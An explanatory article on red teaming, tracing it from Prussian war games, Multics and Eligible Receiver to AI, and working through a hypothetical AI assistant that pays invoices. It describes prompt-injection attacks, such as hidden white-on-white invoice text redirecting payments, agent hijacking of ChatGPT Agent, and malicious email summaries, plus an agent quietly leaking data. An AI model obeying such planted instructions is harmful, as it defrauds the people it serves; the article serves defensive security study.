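# Red teaming of new technologies: what it covers, how it differs from a security audit, and when to do it

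## What red teaming is and where it came from

Red teaming is the practice of having an authorised group attack a system, a plan or an organisation so that its owner learns the weaknesses before a real adversary does. The attacking group is called the red team, and the people who build, own or defend the target are called the blue team. The practice began in armed forces and spread to computer security. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes it as a recognised pillar of risk assessment for artificial intelligence.

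An early case is the attack on Multics, an operating system designed from 1965 onwards to let many users, some with conflicting interests, share one large computer. Security was a primary goal from the start. When the US Air Force proposed a project to strengthen Multics for a Pentagon computer centre, the manufacturer, Honeywell, at first declined, saying the system was already secure enough. The Air Force therefore had a team attack it. In *Thirty Years Later*, Karger and Schell (2002) look back on the attack, which they wrote up for the Air Force in 1974. The attackers debugged their break-in programs on a duplicate machine before using them against the Multics site at MIT, and they erased the evidence afterwards. They also planted a trap door in the development system at MIT. A trap door is hidden code that lets anyone who knows about it bypass the protections. Honeywell then shipped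 it to the Pentagon with the rest of the software.

The team had made this trap door harmless by leaving it one instruction short of a working attack, and their published report hinted at it. Nobody found it until about a year after publication, when it returned an odd error during an intensive security audit at a General Motors site. Honeywell's engineers were not especially careless, since Karger and Schell still rated Multics above most commercial systems of 2002. But quality assurance mostly checks that software does what it should, so it can miss a well-made trap door, which does nothing unusual until someone uses it.

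### Basic vocabulary

A vulnerability is a weakness that an attacker can use. The attack surface is all the points where an attacker can affect a system. In the Multics case, it included both the machine at MIT where programmers kept the code and the machine in the Pentagon that ran it.

An adversary model describes an attacker's goals, knowledge, skills, access and resources. The Multics team had in mind foreign espionage agents, professionals who would rehearse beforehand and clean up afterwards. If the team had modeled bored students instead, it would have had little reason to worry about how software was distributed.

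A penetration test is an authorised attempt to break into a defined system, and it is usually narrower and shorter than a red-team exercise. For example, a contract to test the Pentagon's computer might well not have covered the route through MIT.

### From war games to computer networks

Armies practiced against opposing teams before the term "red teaming" existed. In 1824 a Prussian lieutenant, Georg Heinrich von Reisswitz, demonstrated a new war game to a group of generals, and within weeks the chief of the general staff had obtained a royal order for every regiment to have a set. *The Prussian "Kriegsspiel"* (Conflict Simulation Group, University of Würzburg, 2019) describes two teams that sit in separate rooms, each with its own map, and write orders to imaginary subordinates. Umpires in another room hold the only map that shows the true position, and they send back partial reports like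 those a field commander would receive. Each team therefore has to plan against an opponent that makes its own decisions and stays mostly out of sight. Other European armies took up the game after Prussia's victories of 1866 and 1870.

The origin of the colours is less certain. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces them to the Prussian game, in which blue pieces stood for Prussia and red for the enemy. Micah Zenko, who wrote a book on red teams, told The Parallax that the term refers to the Soviet Red Army and dates from the 1960s (*Why cybersecurity's future may be in the hands of the devil's advocate*). Both accounts could be right if the colours came from the Prussian game and Americans later coined the term "red team".

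A war game teaches little when the opposing side is not allowed to win. In May 1942 the Japanese navy spent four days gaming its plans for Midway and the operations beyond it. The presiding officer, Rear Admiral Ugaki, overruled the umpires when they ruled against the Japanese side. When someone asked how the carrier force would react if American carriers appeared on its flank, the reply was vague. Nobody prepared for that possibility, and it happened in the battle. *The Role and Status of DoD Red Teaming Activities* (2003), a study by the Defense Science Board, a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense, lists the game among its examples of unsuccessful red teams.

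The Pentagon's Sigma games of 1962 to 1967 failed differently, in that there is little evidence they changed American policy. In the 1964 games, senior officials and officers played the United States and South Vietnam as the blue team, and North Vietnam and the Viet Cong as the red team, while a control group judged the moves and updated the scenario. According to the Hoover Institution's *To War or Not to War* (2024), the games forecast the landing of US marines at Da Nang to within about ten days. They also forecast a long war with more than 500,000 American troops and large protests at home. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* quotes the red team in the 1962 game explaining its strategy: "our objective was to win even though it might take years". Even a red team that plays freely and is right can have no effect if the people in charge have no reason to act on its findings.

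During the same decades, red teaming shifted from testing plans to testing technology. In the early 1970s, the US Navy set up a standing programme to look for ways the Soviet Union might find and threaten its missile submarines. The National Security Agency (NSA), the US agency for signals intelligence and code-breaking, formed red teams in the 1980s to assess the security of classified systems, as Majumdar and colleagues recount.

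The best-known of the NSA's exercises is Eligible Receiver, which the US military ran in June 1997. Martelle (2018), in *Eligible Receiver 97*, reconstructs it from declassified documents. An NSA red team played hostile forces from North Korea, Iran and Cuba that wanted to force a change in American policy. It used off-the-shelf equipment and tools that anyone could get from the internet. The scenario had three parts:

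- an attack on civilian infrastructure, especially the power grids and emergency telephone lines of eight American cities;
- an attack on the military's telephone, fax and computer networks, starting with Pacific Command and going on to the Pentagon;
- physical attacks that drew on the intelligence from the break-ins, including the hijacking of a real ship by role-players.

The team showed that it could compromise the civilian networks, and it got far enough into the military ones to seriously degrade command and control. Keith Abernethy, the red team's chief targeting officer, said that the defenders were on the run by the third day and that his side had used only about 30% of what it could have. This is his estimate of his own side's strength, and it is hard to check because much of the official record is still secret. In December 1998 the Department of Defense set up its first joint cyber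 command, a forerunner of today's US Cyber Command, and Martelle attributes the decision to the exercise.

The Joint Chiefs of Staff's briefing *Eligible Receiver 97-1* (1997) records that, within weeks of the exercise, the NSA had passed about 80% of its list of vulnerabilities to the agency that runs the Pentagon's networks. Technical staff were visiting the affected commands, and planners intended to test the recommended fixes in later exercises. The fixes did not come fast enough to stop real intruders from getting into Defense Department computers within months, in an incident the military named Solar Sunrise. In later slides, the Joint Chiefs of Staff stated that the intrusions "confirmed" the findings of Eligible Receiver, including the lack of an effective warning system. This is unusually good evidence for a red team's conclusions, because there is usually no real attack to compare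 them with.

Red teaming came late to AI. Majumdar and colleagues note that when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, few people in the field knew the term unless they had a military or security background. Less than a year later, the hacker conference DEF CON hosted the largest AI red-teaming exercise held until then. Researchers still disagree about what AI red teaming should cover, but some draw on military precedent. *AI Integrity* (2026), for example, cites the military exercise Eligible Receiver in support of government-funded red teams that would try to compromise leading companies' AI systems.

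### Two definitions

*Red Teaming for Program Managers* (Robbins, Clem and colleagues, 2007) defines red teaming as "authorized, adversary-based assessment for defensive purposes". It comes from Sandia National Laboratories, a US nuclear weapons laboratory that also runs a red team for information systems. "Authorized" excludes people who break in without permission, even if they mean well. "Defensive purposes" excludes rehearsals for attacking somebody else. "Adversary-based", the most important term, means that the assessors take account of the motivation, goals, knowledge, skills, tools and means of one or more attackers. The Sandia group therefore wants every programme manager to ask "Secure from whom?" A system that keeps out a curious employee may not keep out a foreign intelligence service, so a buyer learns very little from being told only that it is "secure". Sandia counts penetration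 testing as one of eight types of red teaming.

The Defense Science Board defines red teams more broadly, as groups that an enterprise sets up to challenge its own plans, programmes and assumptions. It distinguishes red teaming from other management tools by its "deliberate challenge", but concedes that the boundary is not sharp. It names three kinds of red team. Surrogate adversaries play the enemy, as the Army's opposing force does in training or as a team does when it breaks into a computer system. Devil's advocates criticise the organisation's thinking and sometimes propose alternatives. The board's example is the commission on ballistic missile threats that Donald Rumsfeld chaired in 1998, which examined the same data as the intelligence agencies and reached different conclusions. Independent advisers, often people who have held senior posts in industry or government, serve as a sounding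 board for whoever convened them.

The definitions differ widely. One sample red-team task in the board's appendix is to raise a hospital's operating-room capacity by 20% without new investment. Sandia's definition excludes this task because it involves no attacker. NDU Press (2017) noted a similar difference in its review of Zenko's book, warning readers that his definition is wider than the common one, which is to look at a problem from an adversary's point of view.

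Under the wide definition, almost any critical committee can call itself a red team. But the narrow one can leave out the questions of whether the organisation should build the system at all and whether it has misjudged who its enemies are. A devil's advocate can ask these questions, while a team that models attackers will tend to accept the system's purpose and ask how someone might defeat it. In practice, one exercise may both model attackers and challenge the organisation's assumptions. The Multics team attacked the system as an adversary would, and its results overturned Honeywell's assumption that the work on security was finished.

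### What is different about a new technology

Unlike a bank installing a vault, the makers of a new technology have no record of past attacks to study, and the attacks that matter may be ones that nobody will design until the technology exists. Planners of US missile defence faced this problem in the 1990s. Standard intelligence assessments extrapolated cautiously from what observers had seen, which was a poor guide to countermeasures against a defence still under development.

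One of their answers was to have people build the countermeasures. The Defense Science Board describes a programme that gave about half a dozen young officers and civilian engineers a problem and access to commercial software, ordinary machine tools and commercial electronics, but no classified information. Over more than a dozen missions, each with different participants, they designed countermeasures to American defences and often built them. Several of the countermeasures worked in flight tests. This approach needs no history of attacks, because it explores what a modestly equipped attacker could do. The board could not tell whether the programme had much influence on missile defence.

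There are also few agreed standards for checking a new technology. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) cites a finding that testing of generative AI, which produces text or images, is fragmented and lacks standard methods. Existing standards tend to cover the older parts of a product, but problems can arise from how the old and new parts combine.

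ChatGPT Agent, which OpenAI released in July 2025, is an example. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), it could operate a web browser, run code and read a user's files in services such as Google Drive. Testers from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found two new traditional software vulnerabilities, which they first thought useless to an attacker because of other protections. Then they combined the two with agent hijacking, in which planted text makes an AI system follow an attacker's instructions, and the attack worked about half the time. Under certain circumstances, it would have let an attacker remotely control the computers the agent could reach in that session and impersonate the user on other websites where the user had logged in. *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), OpenAI's own account of the episode, reports a fix within one business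 day. Someone using a checklist of known software flaws might have found the two vulnerabilities and rated them harmless, as the testers did at first.

Red teaming also covers uses that the makers have not foreseen. Indicator's *How to red team an AI tool for safety* gives the example of people who wandered into a minefield while playing Pokémon Go, a phone game that sends players around the real world to catch imaginary creatures. No attacker was involved, and the software worked as designed. A red team that only looked for ways to break into the game would have missed the danger.

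Robbins and colleagues at Sandia list a new use with possibly unknown consequences as one reason to call in a red team, but their next slide lists an unknown operating environment as a reason to prefer another kind of assessment. The two can be reconciled, because an adversary-based test needs an adversary and a setting, and with a new technology someone has to invent both. Those choices limit what the team can find. If the Multics attackers had pictured only an outsider at a Pentagon terminal, Honeywell would have had no reason to check its own deliveries.

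## What a red team is asked to test

A red team and the target's owner normally agree on the scope of an exercise before any attack begins. They decide what the team attacks, which harms count as findings, which adversaries it imitates, and how much access it has. Each choice keeps the work manageable by leaving something out, and the exercise provides no information about what was left out. A report with no findings is therefore hard to interpret unless the reader knows the scope.

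The target can be a single component, a whole system, the organisation that runs the system, or the decision to build it.

### An assistant that pays invoices

Suppose a building-supplies firm gives an AI assistant access to its email. The assistant picks out invoices, compares them with the firm's orders and pays them through a link to the bank. A manager must approve payments above $5,000. The firm rents the assistant's language model, a program that produces text, from an AI company. Ordinary software around the model fetches the mail, opens attachments and sends payment orders.

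The obvious attack is a prompt injection, a planted instruction of the kind testers have used to hijack ChatGPT Agent. A fraudster sends an invoice with white text on a white background, telling the assistant that the supplier has changed banks and that the money must reach the new account today. A clerk would not see this text, but the model reads it with the rest of the invoice.

| Exercise | What the team does | What it could find | What it would miss |
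|---|---|---|---|
| Model only | Sends text to the language model and reads the replies | The model follows instructions hidden in an invoice. It also writes convincing fake payment reminders on request. | Whether any money would move, and flaws in the software that handles mail and payments |
| Whole system | Emails invoices to a copy of the assistant that has a dummy bank account | The hidden line leads to a payment. Ten invoices for $4,900 all escape the approval rule. An outdated program for opening attachments lets an attacker in. | What the staff do when the assistant asks for approval or behaves oddly |
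| Organisation | Attacks the working firm, with only a few directors informed, and also phones the staff | The manager approves payments in batches without opening them. A clerk changes a supplier's bank details after one phone call. Nobody reads the bank's fraud alerts at weekends. | Whether the firm should let software pay invoices at all |

Testing only the model can mislead in either direction. Even if the model obeys the hidden line, the fraud fails if the payment software refuses any account missing from the firm's supplier list. And a model that replies sensibly to every test question may still make the fraudulent payment. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes between text and actions when it discusses agents, which are AI systems that act through other software. A red team for a model looks for harmful text, while a red team for an agent looks for harmful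 actions, which may take many messages and several tools. For example, an agent that stays polite while sending confidential data to an outsider would pass a test for harmful text but fail one for harmful actions.

A wider exercise is not always better, because it can allow far fewer attempts. Someone testing the model on its own can try thousands of wordings overnight, but a team testing the live firm can send only a few odd invoices before a clerk becomes suspicious. The firm may well need both exercises.

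None of the three exercises would test whether the assistant needs the power to pay, which is a question for the decision to build it. The assistant could prepare the payments for a clerk to send, which would stop some of these attacks but take some of the clerk's time.

Microsoft's AI red team has found both the new and the old kinds of flaw. Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025) drew eight lessons from testing more than 100 of the company's generative AI products, and the first is to understand what a system can do and where people will use it. They advise teams to start from the possible impacts and work back to the attacks that could cause them. For the building-supplies firm, the starting point would be money leaving the account. In a similar example of theirs, a scammer hides instructions in an email to someone whose AI assistant summarises the mail, and the summary then contains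 a malicious link.

They also describe an app that processed video with an outdated software component. An attacker could have uploaded a specially made video file to reach the service's internal resources. Flaws of this kind are much older than generative AI, and testing the model alone would not have found this one.

### Which harms count

Theft is the obvious harm for the building-supplies firm, but the assistant might also reveal salaries to anyone who asks by email, or pay invoices late when they are in Polish. A team of fraud specialists would probably not look for late payments, and the affected suppliers have no say in what the team is asked to test.

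Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024), in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, sorted 104 research papers by the kind of harm they tested for. Of these, 69 tested only for harms whose definition or seriousness people dispute, such as hate speech, and 19 tested only for harms that everyone would reject in any context, such as leaking private information. Another 14 covered both kinds, and two covered neither. Feffer and colleagues concluded that researchers spend too much effort on output that may be acceptable in some contexts.

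The count is weaker evidence than it looks. The search included papers on "jailbreaks" as well as "red-teaming", and a jailbreak is an input that makes an AI model give help it was trained to refuse. Papers on jailbreaks therefore deal with forbidden requests, many of which fall into the disputed group. Disputed harms can also be serious. The group includes tests of whether a model will explain how to build a bomb, because some people would accept an answer in some contexts.

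When people disagree about whether something is harmful, someone has to decide. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge* (Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues, 2024) compares AI companies with early social media platforms, which asked their own engineers and other employees to judge what was harmful. Those employees often underestimated the harm to women and minorities. AI companies have brought in some outsiders. OpenAI consulted more than 50 experts before it released GPT-4 in March 2023, but most of them came from cybersecurity or from trust and safety, the departments that police online platforms. The comparison is plausible, though the essay relies on observation and earlier scholarship and has no new data on red teams. Gillespie and his co-authors, who work at Microsoft Research, point out that outsiders have few chances to study commercial red teams.

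They also want researchers to study red teaming as labour. A tester may have to think like a harasser or a sex trafficker, or play a user with a history of eating disorders who asks for diet advice, and then read the responses. Content moderators have developed post-traumatic stress disorder from comparable material, but there is little research on red-teamers. Some organisers let testers opt out of topics. This is humane, but it can narrow the scope of the test, because a topic that every tester declines goes untested unless the organiser finds a specialist for it.

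One way to widen the range of judgments is to open the exercise to the public. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot with the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in late 2024, which was open to any adult resident of the United States and enrolled 457 people. They tried to make a meal planner give harmful advice about food, a travel planner make factual errors, and a film guide reveal spoilers. One aim was to correct in-house teams' habit of favouring the developers' own categories of harm. The pilot did so only in part, because participants chose their attacks but NIST's programme had already defined the three scenarios and the harms to test for. An exercise in Singapore at about the same time drew more on local judgments and tested for bias across nine countries and languages.

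*A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* describes the usual arrangement for automated red teaming, in which one AI model writes attacks, the target responds, and another model judges the responses. A harm that the judge cannot recognise will not appear in the results. If the judge sees only the invoice assistant's messages, it will pass a polite reply even if the assistant also paid a thief. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* reports that Microsoft's attack tool PyRIT can now score what an agent does with its tools as well as what it writes.

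### Which attackers, and how much access

A stranger who emails the building-supplies firm has to get a new bank account past its checks. A dishonest supplier already has an approved account and only needs to inflate a bill. A clerk knows about the $5,000 limit and can stay below it. If the red team plays only the stranger, the firm may spend its money on checking new bank accounts, which wouldn't stop the supplier or the clerk. Majumdar and colleagues note that most AI experts fail to consider insiders.

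A system can fail even when no one is attacking it. Bullwinkel and colleagues say a red team should also consider the actions of ordinary users with no bad intentions. For example, an employee might forward an old invoice to the assistant to ask a question about it, and the assistant might pay the invoice again.

Researchers also disagree about what an attacker can do. In some of the papers that Feffer and colleagues reviewed, attackers can only type messages to a model. In others, they can tamper with its training data, or have enough computing power to search automatically for strings of text that defeat its safeguards. These assumptions lead to different tests, and a defence against typed messages may be useless against corrupted training data.

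Access covers what the team may see and use, and for how long. Feffer and colleagues also examined six real exercises, from 2023 and earlier, in which companies or conference organisers tested language models. Testers from crowdwork sites or live events could only send messages to the model, and they spent roughly 30 to 50 minutes on a task. Experts had more freedom, and some worked on versions of the model without its safety measures. In two cases the red teaming lasted six or seven months before release. Because the short sessions left little time, some testers kept returning to whichever kind of harm was easiest to produce. Harms that take longer to produce may have gone completely untested.

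More access also has a drawback. A team that can read the invoice assistant's code will find the approval limit within an hour, but it will not learn how long a stranger would take to find it. But a team with only an email account might run out of time before finding the limit, and the firm could wrongly conclude that nobody else would find it. One compromise is to give the team whatever a patient attacker would eventually obtain, such as the Multics team's duplicate machine.

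### The dispute over AI

Majumdar and colleagues argue that AI red teaming has become too narrow. In their account, red teaming began as a way to question plans and assumptions, but AI companies mostly use it to find flaws in models they have already built. They want it to work at two levels:

- Micro-level, or model, red teaming explores the limits of the model and its behaviour in unusual cases, and looks for risks in the model itself.
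- Macro-level, or system, red teaming covers the whole life of the product, from the first idea to retirement. It includes the data, the surrounding software, the users and the organisation, and it starts by asking whether the problem needs AI.

Findings at one level should change the work at the other. If a model test shows that the assistant's model obeys hidden text, the firm should reconsider its approval limit. If staff start forwarding contracts to the assistant, the team should test the model on contracts.

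They base their case on argument and earlier literature, not on a count of exercises. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) similarly finds that current practice tends to cover risks that are easy to measure, matter for regulatory compliance or have caused public controversy. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, also objects to defining red teaming as attacks with prompts, the text that users type to a model. That definition leaves out AI systems that do not work with language, such as one that inspects machine parts for cracks.

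Microsoft is a partial exception. According to SC Media's *Microsoft shares insights from red teaming 100 GenAI products*, the company's team carried out 80 operations on those products from 2021 onwards. Apps and features made up 45% of the products, models 24%, plugins 16% and copilots (AI assistants) 15%, so about three quarters of the targets were more than a model alone. The figures do not show how far beyond the model the team looked, and Microsoft is unusual in having had an AI red team since 2018. But the complaint probably fits published research better than the largest companies.

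Smaller companies face a different problem when they build applications on somebody else's model. Kennedy and colleagues warn that such developers may be unable or unwilling to run their own tests, and may simply trust that the model is safe. The AI company that supplies the invoice assistant's model may have tested the model thoroughly, but it hasn't tested this firm's link to the bank.

Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025), in *From Firewalls to Frontiers*, also want teams to test whole systems, but for a different reason. They argue that AI red teaming should be a branch of cyber red teaming, the older practice of testing computer systems and networks. They regard imitating an attacker as the defining feature of red teaming. Real attackers look for the weakest point, whether that is a model or a mail server, so a team that tests only one or the other is not imitating them.

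One comparison sorted 99 papers on AI red teaming and 69 on cyber red teaming by the stages of an exercise that each paper covers. All of the AI papers describe an attack on an AI component, and none of the cyber papers do. None of the AI papers cover agreeing on goals and limits with the client before the exercise, scanning the target, analysing its vulnerabilities or exploiting ordinary software.

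Part of this contrast comes from how the papers are sorted, since a paper counts as AI red teaming largely because it attacks AI. The missing preparation stage is more interesting, but it also has an innocent explanation, since an academic who publishes a new jailbreak usually has no client to agree limits with. Published papers are also an imperfect guide to practice. Microsoft's AI team, for example, did exploit ordinary software in the video app. The comparison is convincing evidence that the two research communities write about different things, but weaker evidence that working red teams have the same gaps.

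Sinha and colleagues expect cyber and AI red teams both to gain from a merger. Cyber teams would learn about failures peculiar to AI, including some that nobody knows how to patch. AI teams would adopt tested methods for modelling attackers, agreeing on rules and telling other companies about flaws. To show what can happen when other companies aren't told, they cite researchers who found a way to extract a model's training data and told OpenAI. OpenAI fixed the flaw, but Google later released models with the same vulnerability.

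Opponents argue that AI differs in kind from other software, so the rules of cybersecurity would impose the wrong structure on a field that is still changing quickly. They want separate centres for reporting AI flaws and separate reward schemes for people who find them. One practitioner account, published by the industry body Cloud Security Alliance, describes AI red teaming as fundamentally different from traditional security work. Sinha and colleagues reply that attackers ignore the distinction. They add that a system can be unsafe even when each component is safe, and that good controls can make up for unsafe components. The supplier list in the invoice example is such a control, and only a team that tests the model and the software together can tell whether it works.

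This reply is strong for harms caused by an attacker but weaker for others, such as a chatbot's bad advice to a lonely teenager. Sinha and colleagues accept that cyber red teams have mostly focused on harm to organisations, and they recommend consulting psychologists, sociologists, chemists or virologists when the scope is wider. But a cyber team that hires a psychologist to study such advice is doing much the same work as a separate AI team would, so the remaining dispute is mainly about who should run that work. Majumdar and colleagues, who also want AI teams to learn from cybersecurity, concede that its methods may not transfer fully, partly because AI systems behave probabilistically, so a hidden instruction that fails once may work later with no change to the system.

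At the building-supplies firm, a red team following Sinha's proposal would first ask who wants to steal from the firm and what those people can do, while a team following Majumdar's would first ask why the firm wants software to pay its bills. Sandia's and the Defense Science Board's definitions of red teaming differ in the same way.

### Does the term cover too much?

In October 2023, the US government's *Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023) defined AI red teaming broadly, as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system". Under this definition, red teams "most often" use adversarial methods but don't have to, and an AI system is anything that operates even partly using AI. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy pointed out that this is broader than the usual meaning of red teaming in security. Checking whether the invoice assistant misreads handwriting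 could have counted as red teaming under the order.

President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025. The White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025) lists it among 78 revoked orders and memoranda and does not mention red teaming. The Record's *White House unveils pared-back AI executive order* reports that a 2026 order provides for voluntary government testing of AI models within 30 days of their public release. Companies that take part may face questions about their red-teaming results, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*.

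*AI Red Teaming*, from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, describes the practice as third-party evaluation of safety and security. Taken literally, this excludes all of the Microsoft red team's work on Microsoft's own products. Under the 2023 order, by contrast, teams were expected to work with developers.

The term "red teaming" is arguably too broad to be useful. It covers both seven months of expert attacks and a volunteer's half-hour with a chatbot, so a customer who hears that a company has "red-teamed" its product can't tell how thoroughly it was tested. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) notes that automated methods have also blurred the line between red teaming and benchmarking, which means running a standard set of tests. Feffer and colleagues accept red teaming as a "big-tent idea", but say that offering it as the answer to every worry about AI verges on "security theater".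 All six exercises they studied found problematic behaviour, and none led to a decision against release. That could be reasonable if the developers fixed the problems first, but outsiders often could not tell whether they had.

"Red teaming" is a broad term, but that does little harm when each exercise has a precise scope. "Inspection" covers both restaurants and bridges without confusing anyone, because each inspector has a list of what to check. Feffer and colleagues offer a similar list for AI, with questions to answer before, during and after an exercise. These include which version of the model the team will test, what level of risk is acceptable, whether the team's resources match a real adversary's, and who is responsible for the fixes. *Comparison requires valid measurement* sets a stricter standard for teams that report numbers. Before anyone treats the results as a measure of safety,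 the team should state what quantity it is estimating, which attacks it assumes, and how probable it takes each one to be.

This answers the critic only if outsiders can see the scope. Feffer and colleagues found no standard for what companies should disclose across the six exercises, and examples of the harmful behaviour were released for only three. A law that requires "red teaming" but leaves the scope to the company would let it choose the easiest exercise. The building-supplies firm could truthfully tell its insurer that it had red-teamed the assistant, but the insurer would learn much more from hearing that two testers spent three weeks posing as a dishonest supplier, worked on a copy of the assistant, and never contacted the staff.

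## How a red-team exercise runs, from objective to fix

If the building-supplies firm hires two testers to pose as a dishonest supplier for three weeks, the testers will spend only part of that time attacking the assistant. They and the firm first have to agree on an objective, a model of the adversary and the rules of engagement. The testers then study the target and plan their attacks. The attacks are followed by a report, repairs and a retest. Published methods divide this work into different numbers of phases. The *GenAI Red Teaming Manual Version 1.0* (2026) from OWASP, a non-profit foundation for software security, has eight. The *Guide to Red Teaming Methodology on AI Safety Annex* from Japan's AI Safety Institute (AISI) has three. Both start with planning and end with repairs or plans for them.

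### The objective

The firm begins with a worry, for example that a supplier might trick the assistant into overpaying. It should end this stage with a question the exercise can answer and a decision that depends on the answer. "Can a supplier get paid for goods it never delivered, and if so, should we lower the $5,000 approval limit?" is much better than "Is the assistant secure?", which is too vague. Robbins and colleagues at Sandia want managers to plan how they will use the results before they hire anyone. They also say that being unprepared for an extreme answer is a reason to choose another kind of assessment.

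Often nobody writes down the question a red team is meant to answer. Members of the Defense Science Board's task force said they had rarely received a clear objective when they served on red teams.

The firm and the testers also need to agree on written rules for what counts as a successful attack, such as whether it counts if the assistant orders a false payment that the bank then blocks. Without such rules, two graders can read the same conversation and disagree about whether anything went wrong. Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli (2026), in *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse*, explain how Scale AI, a company that sells such testing, handles a similar problem with models that might help computer criminals. Graders score the user's request before they read the model's reply, because the same request looks innocent next to a harmless reply and malicious next to a dangerous one.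 Then they score how much closer the reply brought the user to causing harm. For example, they rate a working scanner as a medium finding if the user wanted it for their own code, but as critical if the request named a victim.

The objective also determines which type of exercise the firm needs. The table gives Sandia's eight types, with an invented question for each. The types overlap, and Robbins and colleagues expect many real assessments to combine several.

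| Type | Purpose | A question for the building-supplies firm |
|---|---|---|
| Design assurance | Help ensure that a system will do its job in a hostile environment, usually in cooperation with its developers | Should the planned assistant be able to add new suppliers? |
| Hypothesis testing | Confirm or reject a specific claim, or compare competing options | Does a filter for hidden text reduce false payments? |
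| Benchmarking | Set a baseline and measure progress against it | Is the new version harder to trick than the old one? |
| Behavioural | Record how a particular adversary might act, what might deter it and which signs would give it away | What would a dishonest supplier do in the months before a large fraud? |
| Gaming | Explore scenarios in a simulated setting, mainly where people make the decisions | What would the directors do on the day they discovered a fraud? |
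| Penetration testing | Find out whether and how a team can defeat the controls on access | Can an outsider get into the assistant's mailbox? |
| Operational | Try to defeat the system's mission in live or realistic conditions, often to train or test staff | Would the clerks notice false payments in a normal week? |
| Analytical | Use formal and mathematical methods to find and compare an adversary's options | Which route to a false payment is most likely to work? |

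### The adversary model and contact with the builders

The testers next use the objective and what the firm knows about likely attackers to describe the adversary they will play, and this description limits what they may do. Their dishonest supplier has an approved account, knows how the firm likes its invoices and can wait months between attempts, but has never seen the assistant's code. Large banks can afford more research into their likely attackers. The European Central Bank's *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025) sets out how to attack financial firms' live systems under controlled conditions. A specialist provider gathers intelligence on who might attack a particular firm and how, and the red team imitates those attackers.

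A common mistake at this stage is mirror-imaging, which means assuming that the adversary shares the testers' culture and habits. Security engineers playing a supplier might attack the software first, while a real supplier might add 3% to every bill and hope nobody checks.

Another choice is how closely the red team should work with the people who build the system. The US missile defence programme tried both extremes, according to the Defense Science Board. Its threat-based teams worked out what another country might build in response to an American defence, and described sets of devices that could help that country's missiles get through. These teams typically had little contact with the builders. The capability-based teams looked for inherent weaknesses in the defence itself. They were as interested in the builders' assumptions about the threat as in what the system could actually do, so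 they needed a constant and detailed exchange of information with the builders.

Neither approach worked especially well. The programme generally used the threat-based teams' descriptions to evaluate its designs, but it based the designs on the threats in intelligence assessments, so the teams had little influence. Capability-based work reached the builders more directly, but the board had the impression that this exchange had been difficult to achieve and sustain despite good intentions. The agency's director tried to help by limiting the red team to certain critical issues and by using a prominent white team, a neutral group that oversees an exercise, to bring the two sides together.

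A red team that has no direct contact with the builders can show how much an outsider could work out. The programme also had a team made up entirely of British citizens, who studied the American system this way, using unclassified US sources and foreign ones. Regular meetings with the builders would have spoiled the test. But when the aim is to find and fix flaws, cooperation is usually better. Robbins and colleagues report that cooperative assessments usually cost less, often uncover more vulnerabilities and are more likely to produce immediate improvements. The firm's testers have only three weeks, so they should probably talk to the assistant's developers.

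### Rules of engagement and reconnaissance

The rules of engagement are the written permission for the exercise, based on the objective and the adversary model. They state what the team may do, to which systems and when, and who can stop the exercise. The firm's testers may attack a copy of the assistant that has a dummy bank account, but they may not contact the staff.

Attacks on working systems need stricter control. The ECB warns that its tests could crash or damage a system, or lose or disclose data. A small control team inside the bank manages these risks without telling the defenders about the test. Some realistic steps, such as gathering employees' passwords or sending people into the building under a false identity, also need a lawyer's approval.

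Rules that are too loose may let the testers cause the damage the firm hired them to prevent, but overly tight rules stop them from acting as a real attacker would. In this exercise the testers are not allowed to contact staff, so they cannot find out whether a phone call would persuade a clerk to change a supplier's bank details.

During reconnaissance, the team studies the target within these rules and maps the attack surface. From ordinary correspondence, the supplier could learn which file types the assistant opens, which days it makes payments and how it words a refusal. The owner can speed this up by handing over documents, and Robbins and colleagues note that this generally lowers the cost.

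The usual problem with reconnaissance is lack of time. A supplier with a two-year contract can study the assistant for two years, but the testers may have four days. They could easily miss an attack that depends on knowing how the firm closes its accounts in December.

### Planning with an attack tree

Reconnaissance usually produces more ideas than the team has time to try. The team can choose among them by drawing an attack tree, a diagram with the attacker's goal at the top and the ways to reach it branching out below. Some branches are alternatives, and the attacker needs only one of them, while others are steps that the attacker must complete in full.

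In this example, the testers have found two ways to make the assistant order a false payment. They could hide an instruction in an invoice, or they could use a clerk's stolen password. Either way, the payment then has to pass a check in the payment software, which compares it with the delivery records. The probabilities are invented:

- Goal: the firm pays for goods that it never received. This requires both of the following.
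  - The assistant orders a false payment. Either path is enough.
    - A planted instruction works: 0.10
    - A stolen password works: 0.05
  - The payment check fails to stop it: 0.20

The probability that both paths fail is 0.90 × 0.95 = 0.855, so the probability that at least one works is 0.145. Multiplying by the check's failure rate gives the total risk:

0.20 × (1 − 0.90 × 0.95) = 0.029

The firm can now compare two repairs. If it halves the check's failure rate to 0.10, the total risk falls to 0.0145. If it removes the planted instruction path, only the stolen password remains, and the risk falls to 0.05 × 0.20 = 0.010. On these numbers, the second repair is better.

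That ranking depends on the estimated probability of a stolen password. If the true probability is above about 0.09, halving the check's failure rate is better. The testers have little basis for estimating it, because attackers often steal passwords by deceiving staff, and the rules forbid the testers from contacting staff. A better check would also help against attack paths nobody has thought of, as long as they go through it.

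The calculation also assumes that the two paths are independent and that the check is equally likely to fail for both. Suppose the clerk's password also opens the delivery records. A thief could then enter a false delivery, and the check would stop nothing on that path. The total risk would be 1 − 0.98 × 0.95 = 0.069, more than twice the original figure. Missing a connection like this can distort the estimate more than a slightly wrong number. These figures assume one attempt on each path, and repeated attempts would raise them.

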